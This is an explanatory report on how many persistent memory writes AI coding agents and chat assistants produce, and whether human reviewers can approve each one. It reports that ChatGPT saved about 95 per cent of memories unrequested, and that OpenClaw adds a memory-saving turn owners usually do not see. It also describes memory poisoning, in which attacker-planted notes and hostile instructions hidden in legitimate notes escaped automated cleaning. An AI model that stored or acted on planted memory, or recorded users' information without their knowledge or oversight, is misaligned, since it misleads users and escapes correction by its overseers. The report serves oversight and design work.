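# How many memory writes AI agents produce, and how many people can review

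## What a memory write is and how a person approves one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through software tools and reads the result until it has finished a task. A coding agent, for example, reads files, edits them and runs commands in a software project. Each session starts with a fresh context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at once, so information from earlier sessions is lost unless the system saved it. Persistent memory is text that an agent system stores outside the model and feeds back to it in later sessions.

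A saved note lets an AI agent use what it learned in an earlier session. SSW, a software consultancy, describes an agent that has the right test command by the end of one day but tries the wrong one again in a new session the next morning. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the example of a developer who asks the agent to remember that a project's API tests need a local Redis instance (a database server running on the developer's own machine). Claude Code saves this fact in a small text file and lists the file in an index, MEMORY.md, which it loads, up to a size limit, at the start of every later conversation in the same project. Before running the tests in a later session, the agent can open the note and start Redis. Without the note, it would run the tests, see them fail, and perhaps start repairing correct code.

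The same persistence is the reason to want a person's approval. A note that is wrong, that an attacker planted through a web page the agent read, or that shifts the agent's goal will keep affecting the agent's work in every session that loads it. A reviewer can reject the note with one decision before it is stored. To remove it later, someone has to notice that the agent is misbehaving and trace the fault to a line of text that nobody remembers.

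A memory write is one addition, change or deletion in a store that an agent's later sessions will read. Deletions count because removing the Redis note changes the next session, just as adding it did. Instruction files that people write by hand do not count. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a source-code survey of thirteen open-source coding agents, also excludes such files from persistent memory because the agent never updates them. If an agent does edit one, that edit is a memory write. A candidate write is a proposed memory write that no one has approved and that has not yet entered the store. Per-write approval is a rule that each memory write takes effect only after a person has accepted that write.

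### Four write paths, and four counts for the same work

A write path is the mechanism that produces memory writes. There are four, and a single product may use several.

Some memory writes happen when the model decides during a session that something is worth keeping and saves it. Claude Code does this, and so does Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor and has a tool for creating rule files. Anthropic notes that Claude Code does not save something every session and skips whatever it could work out again from the code.

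In background extraction, a separate process reads the transcripts of past sessions and selects what to draft as notes. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has such a feature. According to the feature's documentation, *Auto Memory*, the process considers only sessions that have been idle for at least three hours and contain at least ten user messages. It drafts notes only when the evidence is strong, so many runs produce none.

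Saving every step involves no judgement about what to keep. OpenCode, an open-source agent, stores every message and tool output of a session in a database, along with token counts and costs, so a user can resume an interrupted session with its full context.

Consolidation is a background pass that merges, rewrites or deletes existing memories. OpenAI's *Memories*, which documents the memory feature of its coding agent Codex, lists separate model settings for extracting memories from each conversation and for consolidating them across all conversations.

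To illustrate the difference in counts, suppose that a developer sends twelve messages in a session and corrects the agent twice, and that the session log holds eighty messages and tool results in all.

| Write path | What sets it off | Writes from the invented session |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice | The model judges a fact worth keeping | 2, if it saves each correction |
| Background extraction | A process reads the idle transcript | 0 to 2, depending on how strong it finds the evidence |
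| Capture at every step | Each message and tool result | 80 |
| Consolidation | A background pass over the whole store | None tied to this session; perhaps 50 when the pass runs |

Even the small numbers depend on what is counted as a write. Claude Code keeps one file per memory plus an index, so saving two corrections creates two new files and requires at least one index edit. Counting file changes would therefore give three or four writes where the interface shows two memories. The figure of eighty also needs qualifying, because records kept only so that a user can resume a session are memory writes if a later session reads them, and many will never be read.

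The choice of unit matters most for consolidation. Suppose that one pass changes fifty memories. A log of background jobs records one event, and a reviewer who receives the changes as a single list of differences can accept them all with one click. By the definition above, the pass makes fifty memory writes. That count is more useful for estimating review work, because any of the fifty altered entries may now be wrong, and a person who really checks the pass has to judge each one, however the software packages them. The write rate, the number of candidate writes per agent per day (or per task, where stated), therefore means little unless the write path and unit are given with it.

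### Who writes and who reviews in current coding agents

In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues examined the July 2026 source code of eleven coding agents (for Claude Code, they used a circulated snapshot). They found that persistent memory designs differ mainly in who writes the memory and who reviews it.

Codex goes furthest in leaving both jobs to software. A background process extracts memories from recent sessions into a database and removes secrets. A second agent then consolidates the memories into files, working from a list of differences between the old files and the new material. It runs in a sandbox without network access and doesn't ask anyone for approval. The files are kept in a folder under git, a version-control tool, so there is an earlier version to compare each consolidation against. A user can look at the files afterwards, though OpenAI advises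 treating them as generated state and not relying on hand edits as the main means of control. The controls it offers apply to whole conversations, and a user can decide whether a given conversation may be used for future memories. The feature is off by default.

Gemini CLI has a person review extracted memories before it stores them, and Barbaste and colleagues found no other system among the eleven that does. Rombaut's survey, from April 2026, describes an older design in which the model called a tool named save_memory, which appended text to GEMINI.md, a file that later sessions loaded. On 12 May the contributor SandyTao520 (2026) submitted a change to Gemini CLI's code that removed the tool, and by July Barbaste and colleagues found two ways to update memory in its place. The model can edit GEMINI.md or a private memory file directly with its ordinary editing tools. The background extraction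 process can also draft proposed changes as patch files, which list the lines to add and remove, and leave them in an inbox.

When a run has produced candidates, Gemini CLI shows a message with the number waiting. The user types "/memory inbox" to open a dialog that groups them into memory updates, new skills (reusable written procedures) and changes to existing skills. The user can read each skill in full and promote or discard it, and can see the changes each memory patch would make and apply or dismiss it. Each patch must be applied or dismissed as a whole, even if it contains several changes. The extraction process cannot edit the active memory files or propose changes to the project instructions that a team shares.

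The gate covers only background extraction. When the model edits a memory file directly, Gemini CLI presumably treats the edit like any other file edit, prompting the user for consent in its default mode and applying the edit without a prompt in the mode that accepts edits automatically. The inbox is also experimental and, like Codex's memories, off by default.

Claude Code, OpenHands and Hermes let the model write to memory directly. Claude Code keeps a folder of notes for each project, has this on by default in local sessions, and shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when it updates the folder. The user can open, correct or delete the notes only after they have been saved. Rombaut found no persistent memory in OpenHands in April, but its prompt now instructs the model to record durable facts in AGENTS.md, a file that several coding agents read as project instructions. Hermes keeps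 two short files with a fixed maximum length. A note saved mid-session is written to disk at once but does not change that session's prompt, because Hermes loads the files as a frozen copy. A person could catch a bad note before a later session loads it, but the design includes no step for reviewing it. Hermes does scan memory writes for known patterns of planted instructions.

Barbaste and colleagues list one more model, OpenClaw's, in which a sub-agent handles memory just before each reply. This model is more about retrieving memories than approving them. By design, Pi and Mini-SWE-Agent keep no memory beyond the session records.

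Per-write approval also exists outside this group of eleven. Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* describes it in the company's own coding assistant. The agent drafts a memory during the conversation, the turn's summary shows "1 Pending Memory", and the user approves, edits or discards the memory in a panel inside the chat. The company says the main challenge was bringing memories to the user's attention without breaking the flow of work, and that creating them was easier.

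### One approval from proposal to log entry

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) specifies the procedure most explicitly. It is a draft message format, with working software, that lets any agent use any compatible memory store. It defines operations for storing, reading, deleting, merging and expiring memories. Suppose an agent using it proposes the Redis note, and the store already holds an older note that the API tests need no database.

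The agent sends a "remember" request with its identifier, the type of memory and the text. It may add a source, an expiry date and a confidence between 0 and 1. By default, the memory is stored without approval. Approval is required only if the request includes a flag for it or matches a policy rule that the operator has set.

If a proposed write needs approval, the software compares it with the current contents of the store and creates a review request. The review request contains the operation, the agent's identifier, the original request, a structured diff of what would change and, optionally, the agent's reasoning.

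While the note is pending, it is in effect still a candidate write. The reference software has already stored it in a database row, but with a special value in the field that normally records a deletion date. Every memory search skips rows with a value in that field, so no session can retrieve the pending note.

The reviewer can then approve the note, which clears the special value and makes the note live, or reject it, which deletes the row either permanently or in a form that someone can restore. The reviewer can also merge the proposal into an existing note or delete the note it replaces. The Redis case needs one of these steps because a plain approval would leave two contradictory notes, and a later session might retrieve either.

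Finally, the software adds an entry with the reviewer's identity to an audit log. By convention, the code only appends to this log, but Munirathinam concedes that anyone with write access to the database file could alter it.

The approval procedure covers storing, deleting and merging memories. By default it does not cover expiry, in which a rule removes memories by age, type, low confidence or disuse, so some memory writes happen without approval even when the operator requires it everywhere else. Merging again makes the unit of counting unclear, because one request names a note to keep and a list of duplicates, so a single approval can retire many entries. The reference interface can also learn to accept candidates automatically after a run of consistent decisions. Such a filtering rule can be measured by its review burden and its false promotions. Review burden is the share of candidate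 writes that the rule still sends to a person, and false promotions are the share of automatically stored memories that should not have been stored.

### What the reviewer sees and what they have to look up

The reviewer of the Redis note has a sentence of text, the older note it conflicts with, the agent's name, and possibly a source, a confidence value and a reason. The confidence value and the reason are weak evidence that the note is true. The confidence value defaults to 1.0, so a 1.0 can mean either that the agent had grounds to be sure or that nobody filled in the field. The reason comes from the agent that proposed the note, and if a web page misled the agent, the reason will probably repeat the page's claim. Munirathinam says plainly that the software cannot distinguish a real fact from a planted one.

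The reviewer has to check elsewhere whether the note is true. They can run the tests with Redis switched off, or open the transcript and see whether the developer stated the requirement or the agent guessed it from one failed run. They also have to judge whether the fact will last, since the tests may need Redis only until someone finishes a migration. TOW's *memory diffs*, a guide to reviewing the facts that an AI system proposes for a company workspace, recommends similar checks. It warns that generated wording may overstate certainty and advises going back to the source whenever a change affects matters such as security, finances or architecture. Its reasons for rejecting a fact include that it is speculative, duplicated or misleadingly broad.

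Some notes are hard to check. Claude Code leaves out what it can derive from the code, so a reviewer can't use the code to confirm most of what it saves, such as a preference, a deadline or the reason for a decision. The evidence for these is in a conversation or in someone's head.

Skimming is also risky. Munirathinam put thirty hostile entries in a test memory store and tried seven ways of cleaning it. When a hostile instruction was inside an otherwise legitimate note from a trusted source, no automatic method removed it without also destroying good memories. The benchmark is small and he built it himself, but a reviewer faces the same difficulty with a note whose first half is correct.

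Decision time is the number of minutes a reviewer spends on one candidate write, including any check of its evidence. The developer who asked for the Redis note an hour earlier can accept it in seconds, but a colleague who reviews for a whole team was not in the conversation and has to open the transcript or run the tests. The review time needed each day is the decision time multiplied by the number of candidate writes that arrive that day. Utilisation is the review time needed as a share of the review time available, and the break-even fleet size is the number of agents at which utilisation reaches 100 per cent.

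## Estimating the writes of a coding agent

The number of memory writes a coding agent produces depends mainly on its write path. When the model decides what to save, published counts range from zero to about two writes per task. A system that recorded each finished piece of work made about 110 writes per task. These counts come from a few experiments and one developer's project, so a team can use them as a starting estimate until it has a count from its own agent.

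### How to count

A write is one entry added, changed or deleted. A new note and its line in an index can count as one write, because a reviewer judges them together. The count also needs a rule for failed attempts. *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) describes a run in which an agent called the save command eleven times and the system's log recorded nine saves. An estimate of review work should count every candidate that would reach a reviewer, including those the reviewer rejects.

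The log records each candidate write with its time, task and write path. If the agent saves through a memory tool, the log can record each call. Claude Code instead edits files in a folder, and the simplest way to count its writes is to put that folder under git and commit it after every session. The differences between commits show additions, changes and deletions, while a count of files at the end of the month misses rewrites and deleted notes. According to Anthropic, parallel working copies of a repository share one folder, so if several agents work there, the log must also record which agent made each edit. Writes can be counted from session transcripts only for a while, because Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but leaves the memory folder alone, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

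For background extraction, the system should log the number of drafts before any filter. For consolidation, one can compare the store before and after the pass and count the entries that differ. Systems that capture activity usually keep it in a database, which makes counting easy. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for coding agents, describes one such system, Claude-Mem. Claude-Mem collects file reads, edits and test runs through hooks, small programs that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed moments such as the start of a session. A background process condenses these into short "observations" and stores each with its project, session and time, so one database query can count the observations in each session.

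The next step is to divide the number of writes, N, by the number of tasks, T, and by the number of active hours, H, meaning hours in which the agent was running:

- writes per task = N / T
- writes per active hour = N / H
- write rate per day = (N / H) × active hours per day

Calculating writes both per task and per active hour is useful because tasks differ in length. An agent that makes two writes in a ten-minute task will fill a reviewer's queue much faster than one that makes two writes in three hours. Calendar days are a poor substitute for active hours because they include days when nobody used the agent.

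A mean on its own can mislead badly. Suppose an agent works on ten tasks and the log shows 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 36 writes. The mean is four per task, but the median is zero and no task had close to four writes. If the log also shows that the 36 came from one consolidation pass, a reviewer can see that the agent itself saves 0.4 notes per task and that an occasional pass changes a few dozen entries at once. Reviewers can learn much more from the median, the quartiles and the busiest day, each given separately for every write path, than from the mean.

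If writes occur independently at a constant rate and none appear in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n per run, at 95 per cent confidence. Five runs without a write are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.6 writes per run. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) had an agent without memory attempt the same 48 coding tasks twice, and nine were solved in only one of the two attempts. An agent that takes different steps through a task may well save different notes, so each task in a test should be run several times.

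### When the model decides what to save

The lowest counts come from Saha's experiment of July 2026. The task was for Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, to add a reverse-order option to the message-sorting component of Apache Camel, an open-source framework for connecting software systems. In five of the runs, the memory tools worked, the memory store started empty, and the project's instruction files mentioned memory 32 times. Each of those runs produced at most one voluntary write.

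To convert this to an hourly rate, we can use the average length that Saha reports for six runs, which are these five plus one that started with notes in the store. That average is 1,433 seconds, or 0.40 hours, so one write per run would be 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 writes per active hour. This is an upper limit, because some of the runs may have had no writes.

In one further run, Saha put four relevant notes in the store beforehand and left the agent to look them up, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. The agent wrote more when the software placed stored notes directly into its context. In one such run, it deleted a note that its own work had made obsolete and saved a new one saying that the task was complete. The run with eleven save calls, which was also of this kind, used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and lasted 1,489 turns, or about one save call every 135 turns.

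These numbers may be low for everyday use, because each run was a single task with no later session to benefit from a note and no developer present to correct the agent. Anthropic describes Claude Code's notes as based on the user's corrections and preferences, so an unattended agent has less to save. Saha also built the memory system under test, and he argues that agents won't use memory voluntarily. He published the raw transcripts, so others can check the counts, but five runs on one task with one model can't establish a typical rate.

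Renor's experiment supports the same conclusion with a larger sample. A small model, Gemma 4 31B, worked on 48 repository tasks with instructions to write a note after every edit and after every answer from a sub-agent exploring the code. It wrote seven notes, or 7 / 48 ≈ 0.15 per run, and none in 42 of the runs. The notes lasted only until the end of the task, so they were not memory writes in the sense used here, but the result shows that asking a model to write notes may have little effect.

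Stronger models with a clearer reason to save do write more. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents streams of 16 to 32 tasks in simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system or a cluster of servers. The tasks within a stream relied on the same facts. The agents had limited resources for looking those facts up again, and instructions on where to store each kind of knowledge. The researchers occasionally changed the application without telling the agent. The table gives the average number of attempted writes per task in the three tasks before a change and in the first task the change affected.

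| Model | Before the change | First affected task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.08 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.31 | 1.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.89 | 1.23 |

These figures include failed attempts and leave out the reviews the agent software ran in the background, so they are not a full count of changes to the store. Most of the tasks also weren't programming tasks. Still, one or two writes per task is a reasonable first guess for a capable coding agent instructed to save what it learns.

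Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many memories Claude Code or Codex saves per session or per day. The closest thing to a measurement for Claude Code is Saha's five runs, in which it never created its own memory folder. In *Your AI assistant's memory should belong to you* (2026), one user reports finding seventeen files in a first memory folder and eighteen more in a wider search. The feature therefore does write in ordinary use, but the report gives no start date or number of sessions from which to calculate a rate. There is no similar report for Codex. Teams using either product will have to count for themselves. They could start with how many times a day their developers correct the agent, assuming each correction leads to about one note.

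### When a background process proposes candidates

The best record from long-term use is *Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026), in which a single developer describes eight months of work with Claude Code on a research project of 633,446 lines of code. He and the agent built a memory system for the project, called SIx Harness. At the end of each session, a background process reads the transcript and proposes entries for decisions and for dead ends, which are approaches that someone tried and gave up. The proposed entries wait in a queue until triage, where each is confirmed, renamed or rejected.

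By the end of August 2026 the process had captured 340 candidates, made up of 154 decisions and 186 dead ends. Triage kept 59 of the decisions and 47 of the dead ends, a total of 106, or 31 per cent. Counting only the confirmed entries would therefore underestimate the work of triage by a factor of more than three. The agent usually did the triage itself and Helwig checked its choices in batches, so the 31 per cent is not a human approval rate.

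Dividing the 340 candidates by eight months would give too low a daily rate, because the project had no memory software at first. Helwig doesn't say when the capture of decisions began. According to his timeline, the database that holds the memories went into use on 24 May, and failures in the capture process appear in his logs from 7 July. If capture began with the database, it ran for 99 days up to 30 August, a rate of 340 / 99 = 3.4 candidates per day. If it began only on 7 July, it ran for 55 days, a rate of 340 / 55 = 6.2 per day. If the process also worked through transcripts from before it was switched on, the true rate would be lower.

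Helwig counts 90 session boundaries in the last two months, or 1.5 per day, but doesn't report active hours. At that rate, 3.4 to 6.2 candidates per day is between two and four per session. That is a little more than the one or two writes per task that Huang and colleagues saw from agents told to save, although a session and a task are not the same length.

The project also had 389 curated memory files, which began to accumulate in January under written conventions. That averages 1.6 files per day over 242 days. This is a minimum for memory writes, because it counts only the files present at the end and leaves out every edit and deletion.

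Between 2 July and 30 August, SIx Harness also logged 78,933 hook invocations in the same record, about 1,316 per day over 60 days. Each is a log line showing that a small program ran, not a memory write, and several programs may run for the same event. The count gives a rough idea of how much activity a system would store if it captured everything, and it is 200 to 400 times the number of candidates that the extraction process proposed.

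The hook log also shows that the work was uneven. It recorded 2,121 invocations during ten days in August that included an idle stretch and a network failure. That is 212 per day, a sixth of the average for the whole period. A reviewer whose queue followed the same pattern would have had little to review during those ten days and much more afterward.

### When the software records every finished step

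The high end of the estimate comes from MemTrace, a memory system that keeps evidence from a coding agent's work so that the agent can recover it after its context window fills up. Each time the agent finishes a unit of work that might be useful later, such as an edit, a test result or the diagnosis of a fault, the software saves it as a permanent record, without needing a model to decide whether it is worth remembering. Each record includes the names of the files it concerns and the state of the repository at the time.

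*MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of agents working on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long engineering tasks from 91 repositories. It found 9,226 records in 84 task runs, a mean of about 110 per run. The count includes only records with a known time and at least one named file, so the full number may be somewhat higher. In separate runs with the same agent software, tasks took 75.3 minutes on average. Dividing 110 records by 1.255 hours gives about 87 records per active hour, which is approximate because the count and the time come from different runs.

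The numbers vary widely, but none is close to zero. Xu and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many model responses an agent without MemTrace had needed for each.

| Task length | Median records per task | Middle half of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 79 | 61 to 112 |
| Medium | 102.5 | 74 to 160 |
| Long | 129 | 92.5 to 218.5 |

Records built up steadily within a run. The median task had 23 records after the first quarter of its log, 52 after half, 75 after three quarters and 102 at the end. A reviewer approving each record would have had new ones to check throughout the run.

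A system that kept every message would store even more. The agent without MemTrace gave a median of 248 responses in a medium-length task, and most of those would have come with at least one tool result. Agents that play games also write many memories when their memory system encourages it. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), agents in winning games wrote a median of 1.87 memories per decision, including entries created by consolidation. The size of their memory store mostly followed the length of the game, which is another reason to measure writes per unit of activity as well as per task.

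The MemTrace records survive when the agent's context is cleared and rebuilt in the middle of a task, but Xu and colleagues leave use across several tasks and sessions to future work, so strictly the records are not yet memory writes. They do indicate how many memory writes there would be if a later session could read the same store. Claude-Mem already carries its observations from one Claude Code session to the next.

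Xu and colleagues also found that 5,261 of the 9,226 records (57 per cent) concerned a file that the agent changed again before the run ended. These changes may not have made the records wrong, since the agent might have edited an unrelated part of the file. But if a person had approved every record as it appeared, more than half would have needed checking again by the end of the run before anyone relied on them.

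MemTrace does some of that checking itself. When the repository changes, it marks stored evidence as no longer current. It did this 16,197 times in 85 runs, or 191 times per task. Each marking changes an entry, so counting them all as memory writes would raise the total from 110 to about 300 per task. But nobody would ask a person to approve each one, and Xu and colleagues point out that the markings follow from a fixed rule and are not confirmed errors. Leaving them out of the estimate is reasonable as long as the omission is stated.

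### The counts on one scale

To compare the counts, we assume that a coding agent completes five tasks a day, or a little over six active hours at the length of the DeepSWE tasks. Helwig's figures are already per day, so they don't depend on this assumption.

| Source | Write path | Per task | Per active hour | Per agent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renor | Agent's own choice, with an instruction to write | 0.15 | not known | 0.7 |
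| Saha | Agent's own choice | 0 to 1 | at most 2.5 | 0 to 5 |
| Huang and colleagues | Agent's own choice, with an instruction to write | 0.9 to 1.9 | not known | 4 to 10 |
| Helwig | Background extraction | 2 to 4 per session | not known | 3.4 to 6.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | Record of each finished step | 110 | 87 | 550 |
| Xu and colleagues, with automatic markings | The same, plus changes to old entries | 300 | 240 | 1,500 |

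The daily figures are estimates, except for Helwig's, which rest on a measured total and an assumed start date. The results also depend on the choice of denominator. Saha's tasks took only about 24 minutes, and if his agent had worked for the same six and a quarter hours at its maximum rate, it would have made 16 writes a day instead of five.

A system that records every finished step makes about a hundred times as many memory writes as an agent that saves at most one note per task. Some of the gap comes from the longer tasks in the MemTrace runs. Per active hour, the difference is 87 writes to 2.5, or about 35 times as many, though the ratio would be larger if Saha's agent wrote less than the maximum. The studies also used different models, tasks and definitions of an entry, so the factor of a hundred is an order-of-magnitude estimate, not a measured effect.

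The other influences that these studies measured are much smaller. In the data from Huang and colleagues, the three OpenAI models differed by a factor of two at most. The median number of MemTrace records grew by a factor of 1.6 from short tasks to long ones. Helwig's project allows a rough comparison in which the developer and the code are the same. Its search index contained 19,065 passages from documents, transcripts and the project's history, 56 times the number of candidate decisions and dead ends. Much of that index probably came from a single import of older material, so 56 is too high for day-to-day work. Even so, changing the model would be unlikely to produce a difference that large.

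A first estimate depends mainly on the write path. An agent that chooses what to save, or a background process that proposes only what seems worth keeping, will probably produce zero to ten candidate writes a day. For an agent that records every finished step, several hundred a day is a safer estimate.

Writes from consolidation have to be added separately, because none of the coding records include the number of entries a pass changes. Their daily count is the number of entries changed per pass multiplied by the number of passes per day. If a nightly pass changed 50 memories, an agent that saved five notes a day would produce 55 candidate writes a day, and nearly all of the review work would come from the pass.

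## Estimating the writes of a personal assistant

A chat assistant makes far fewer memory writes than a coding agent. Two studies of ChatGPT imply roughly one write per hundred prompts, or about one a week for someone who sends twenty prompts a day. Both studies counted writes in a memory system that is no longer ChatGPT's default. Nobody appears to have published a count from ordinary use for personal agents that run all day, so the only available figure is a guess of five to thirty writes a day.

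### Two counts from donated ChatGPT histories

Both research teams paid ChatGPT users to download and donate files containing their full conversation history. The files also recorded each time ChatGPT used "bio", an internal tool that stores, changes or deletes memories.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, most of them in the United States and Europe. They searched for ChatGPT's confirmations of memory updates and found 2,050 memory entries in 1,058 conversations, which contained 22,971 prompts. They then checked the user's message just before each update for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found a request in only 84 cases, which means ChatGPT had saved the other 96 per cent without one.

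Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used the same tool records for a larger group of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had each sent more than ten messages. They found 7,051 memory entries and classed 95 per cent as unrequested. Their list of request words included Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases and allowed for misspellings. Either study's word list could miss an unusually worded request, but the two shares are close enough that the general finding, that most entries are unrequested, seems reliable.

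| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the sample | 80 | 1,057 |
| Users with at least one entry | 65 | 766 |
| Memory entries | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Entries per user | 25.6 | 6.7 |
| Entries per user with at least one | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Prompts counted | 22,971 | 1,086,489 |
| Entries per 100 prompts | 8.9 | 0.65 |

### Why the two rates per prompt differ so much

The first rate per prompt is nearly fourteen times the second, mostly because the two studies counted different sets of prompts. Dash and colleagues' 22,971 prompts come only from conversations in which ChatGPT saved something, so dividing by them overstates how often it saves something across all conversations. Zaman and Hoque's total covers every prompt, including those from the 291 users who had no entries.

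The 80 people belong to a larger pool, which allows a rough correction. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) covers the histories of 300 users, who sent 825,672 prompts, an average of 2,752 each. If the 80 were typical of the 300, they sent about 220,000 prompts. Their 2,050 entries would then amount to 0.93 per 100 prompts, only 1.4 times Zaman and Hoque's figure. The correction fails if the 80 used ChatGPT much more or less than the rest of the pool.

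Recruitment accounts for most of the remaining difference in entries per user. Karnam and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Zaman and Hoque's users came from Clickworker, a site for paid online micro-work, and did not have to meet any such threshold. Half of them had 75 conversations or fewer, so at least half would not have qualified for the first study. On average, the Prolific users sent 2.7 times as many prompts. Multiplying this by the factor of 1.4 gives the almost fourfold gap in entries per user.

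Neither group represents ChatGPT users in general. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), who collected the second dataset, describe it in *How People Use ChatGPT* as a convenience sample in which two thirds of participants were men and many were college students.

The second rate may be too low for people who have memory switched on. All 7,051 entries came from 766 users, and Zaman and Hoque suggest that some of the other users had switched memory off. They don't report how many prompts the 766 sent. If the 766 sent an average number each, their rate was 0.90 entries per 100 prompts. They probably sent more than average, since people who chat more give ChatGPT more to save, and in that case their rate was between 0.65 and 0.90.

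The count of 7,051 entries may also understate the number of writes. Zaman and Hoque grouped the records by conversation and say that each entry corresponds to a single conversation, so they may have counted a conversation with three saves as one entry. Dash and colleagues found 1.9 entries per conversation that had at least one. At that ratio, there would be about 13,700 writes here, or 1.3 per 100 prompts.

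Both datasets also start in December 2022, but ChatGPT had no saved memories until April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about the feature's history and its replacement. Prompts sent before then could not have produced a write, so the rate while memory was available must have been higher than either study implies. How much higher depends on what share of the prompts people sent before April 2024.

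A reasonable estimate for the old system is therefore 0.65 to 1.3 writes per 100 prompts. At an assumed 20 prompts a day, a user would get 0.13 to 0.26 writes a day. Dividing the entries per user by the time since saved memories launched gives a lower rate. Karnam and colleagues collected their data between July 2025 and January 2026, 15 to 21 months after the launch, and 25.6 entries per user over that time is between one and two a month. Users will differ a lot. In the pool of 300, the mean number of conversations per user was 461, with a standard deviation of 531, so some people chatted several times as much as the average.

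### What "dreaming" does to these counts

ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which drew on past chats to curate more memories alongside the saved list. The 2026 version of dreaming no longer needs the list. It synthesises many conversations into a "memory state", which is everything ChatGPT carries forward about the user. This is a form of consolidation that, for example, changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

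OpenAI began the rollout with paying subscribers in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries and free users over the following weeks. Zaman and Hoque report that by September saved entries were no longer the default, although users could switch back to them. As far as they could tell, the data export also no longer contained memory entries, so other researchers can't repeat the two counts on current data.

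The older counts were probably already incomplete. From April 2025, dreaming also affected what ChatGPT remembered, and its changes presumably left no record in the tool that both teams searched. The two rates are best read as counts of saved entries that omit an unknown number of background changes.

Writes per prompt is also the wrong measure under the new system, because the Singapore memory goes out of date even if the user sends nothing. As with other consolidation, the number of writes depends on how often a pass runs and how much it changes, and OpenAI's post gives neither figure.

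For illustration, if a memory state contains 60 statements and a daily pass changes 5 per cent of them, that makes three writes a day, at least eleven times the estimate for saved entries. If the process rewrote the whole text every night, a line-by-line comparison could show 60 changes, most of them only in wording. Any estimate therefore requires first deciding whether rewording a fact counts as a write.

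Users can read a memory summary of the main information ChatGPT has about them, and correct or dismiss details in it. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* describes a second control, memory sources, which shows the information behind a personalised answer and lets users edit or delete it. Both controls let users fix a memory after ChatGPT has stored it, but neither lets them approve each write.

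### Personal agents that run all day

An agent that works for its owner around the clock has more occasions to save something. OpenClaw, an open-source agent of this kind, runs on its owner's machine and keeps its memory in text files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a file of running notes for each day and a separate file, MEMORY.md, for lasting facts, preferences and decisions. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md automatically in private sessions. It doesn't load the daily notes automatically, but its default instructions include reading them, so additions to either kind of file count as memory writes.

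Many of these writes probably happen when a conversation gets long. By default, each time OpenClaw is about to compress the conversation to fit the context window, it inserts one extra turn that prompts the model to save lasting notes. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the owner usually doesn't see this turn, because the model is expected to answer with a code that suppresses the reply.

OpenClaw's consolidation process is also called dreaming. It is off by default, according to the documentation page *Dreaming*. When an owner switches it on, it looks for short-term notes to add to MEMORY.md. A note must pass thresholds for its score, how often the agent has recalled it and how many different queries led to it. According to another part of OpenClaw's documentation, a model then decides whether to add the note, merge it with an existing entry or replace an older one.

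The closest thing to a measured count comes from *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents acquire skills over a long stream of tasks. OpenClaw's consolidation ran every hour and promoted no memories. This was partly because the benchmark left memory search unset, and 10 of the agent's 11 searches failed in the low-effort run. But OpenClaw also promoted nothing in shorter runs where search worked. A separate feature wrote three skills at low effort and none at medium or high effort. The promotion rate is probably above zero in daily use, because an owner who asks about the same people and projects every week would presumably trigger more recalls than a stream of test tasks.

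Without a count from a real deployment, an estimate has to add up its parts:

writes per day = (compressions × notes per compression) + notes saved at other times + changes by consolidation

Every number in the following table is an assumption.

| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Compressions per day | 1 | 4 |
| Notes saved at each compression | 3 | 5 |
| Notes saved at other times | 2 | 5 |
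| Changes by consolidation | 0 (switched off) | 5 |
| Memory writes per day | 5 | 30 |

An owner can replace these guesses by counting changes to the memory files for a week or two, as with a coding agent. The number of compressions is probably the most useful to measure first, because it is multiplied by the number of notes saved each time.

### The user as reviewer

Each user of a personal assistant can review their own memories, so the review time available grows with the number of users. Let N be the number of users, w the candidate writes per user per day, d the decision time in minutes and t the minutes a day that each user will spend on review. The users together need N × w × d minutes and have N × t, which makes utilisation

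(N × w × d) / (N × t) = (w × d) / t

If users review their own assistants' writes, the number of similar users doesn't affect whether approval is feasible, because each user adds both writes and time to review them. A central team has a fixed number of hours, so its utilisation rises with every new user.

At 0.13 to 0.26 writes per user per day, a million users would produce 130,000 to 260,000 candidate writes daily. Assuming each decision takes one minute, a central team would need about 2,200 to 4,300 hours of review every day. If users reviewed their own writes, each would spend one or two minutes a week. The owner of an always-on agent would spend five to thirty minutes a day, on the estimates above, and at the upper end many would probably give up.

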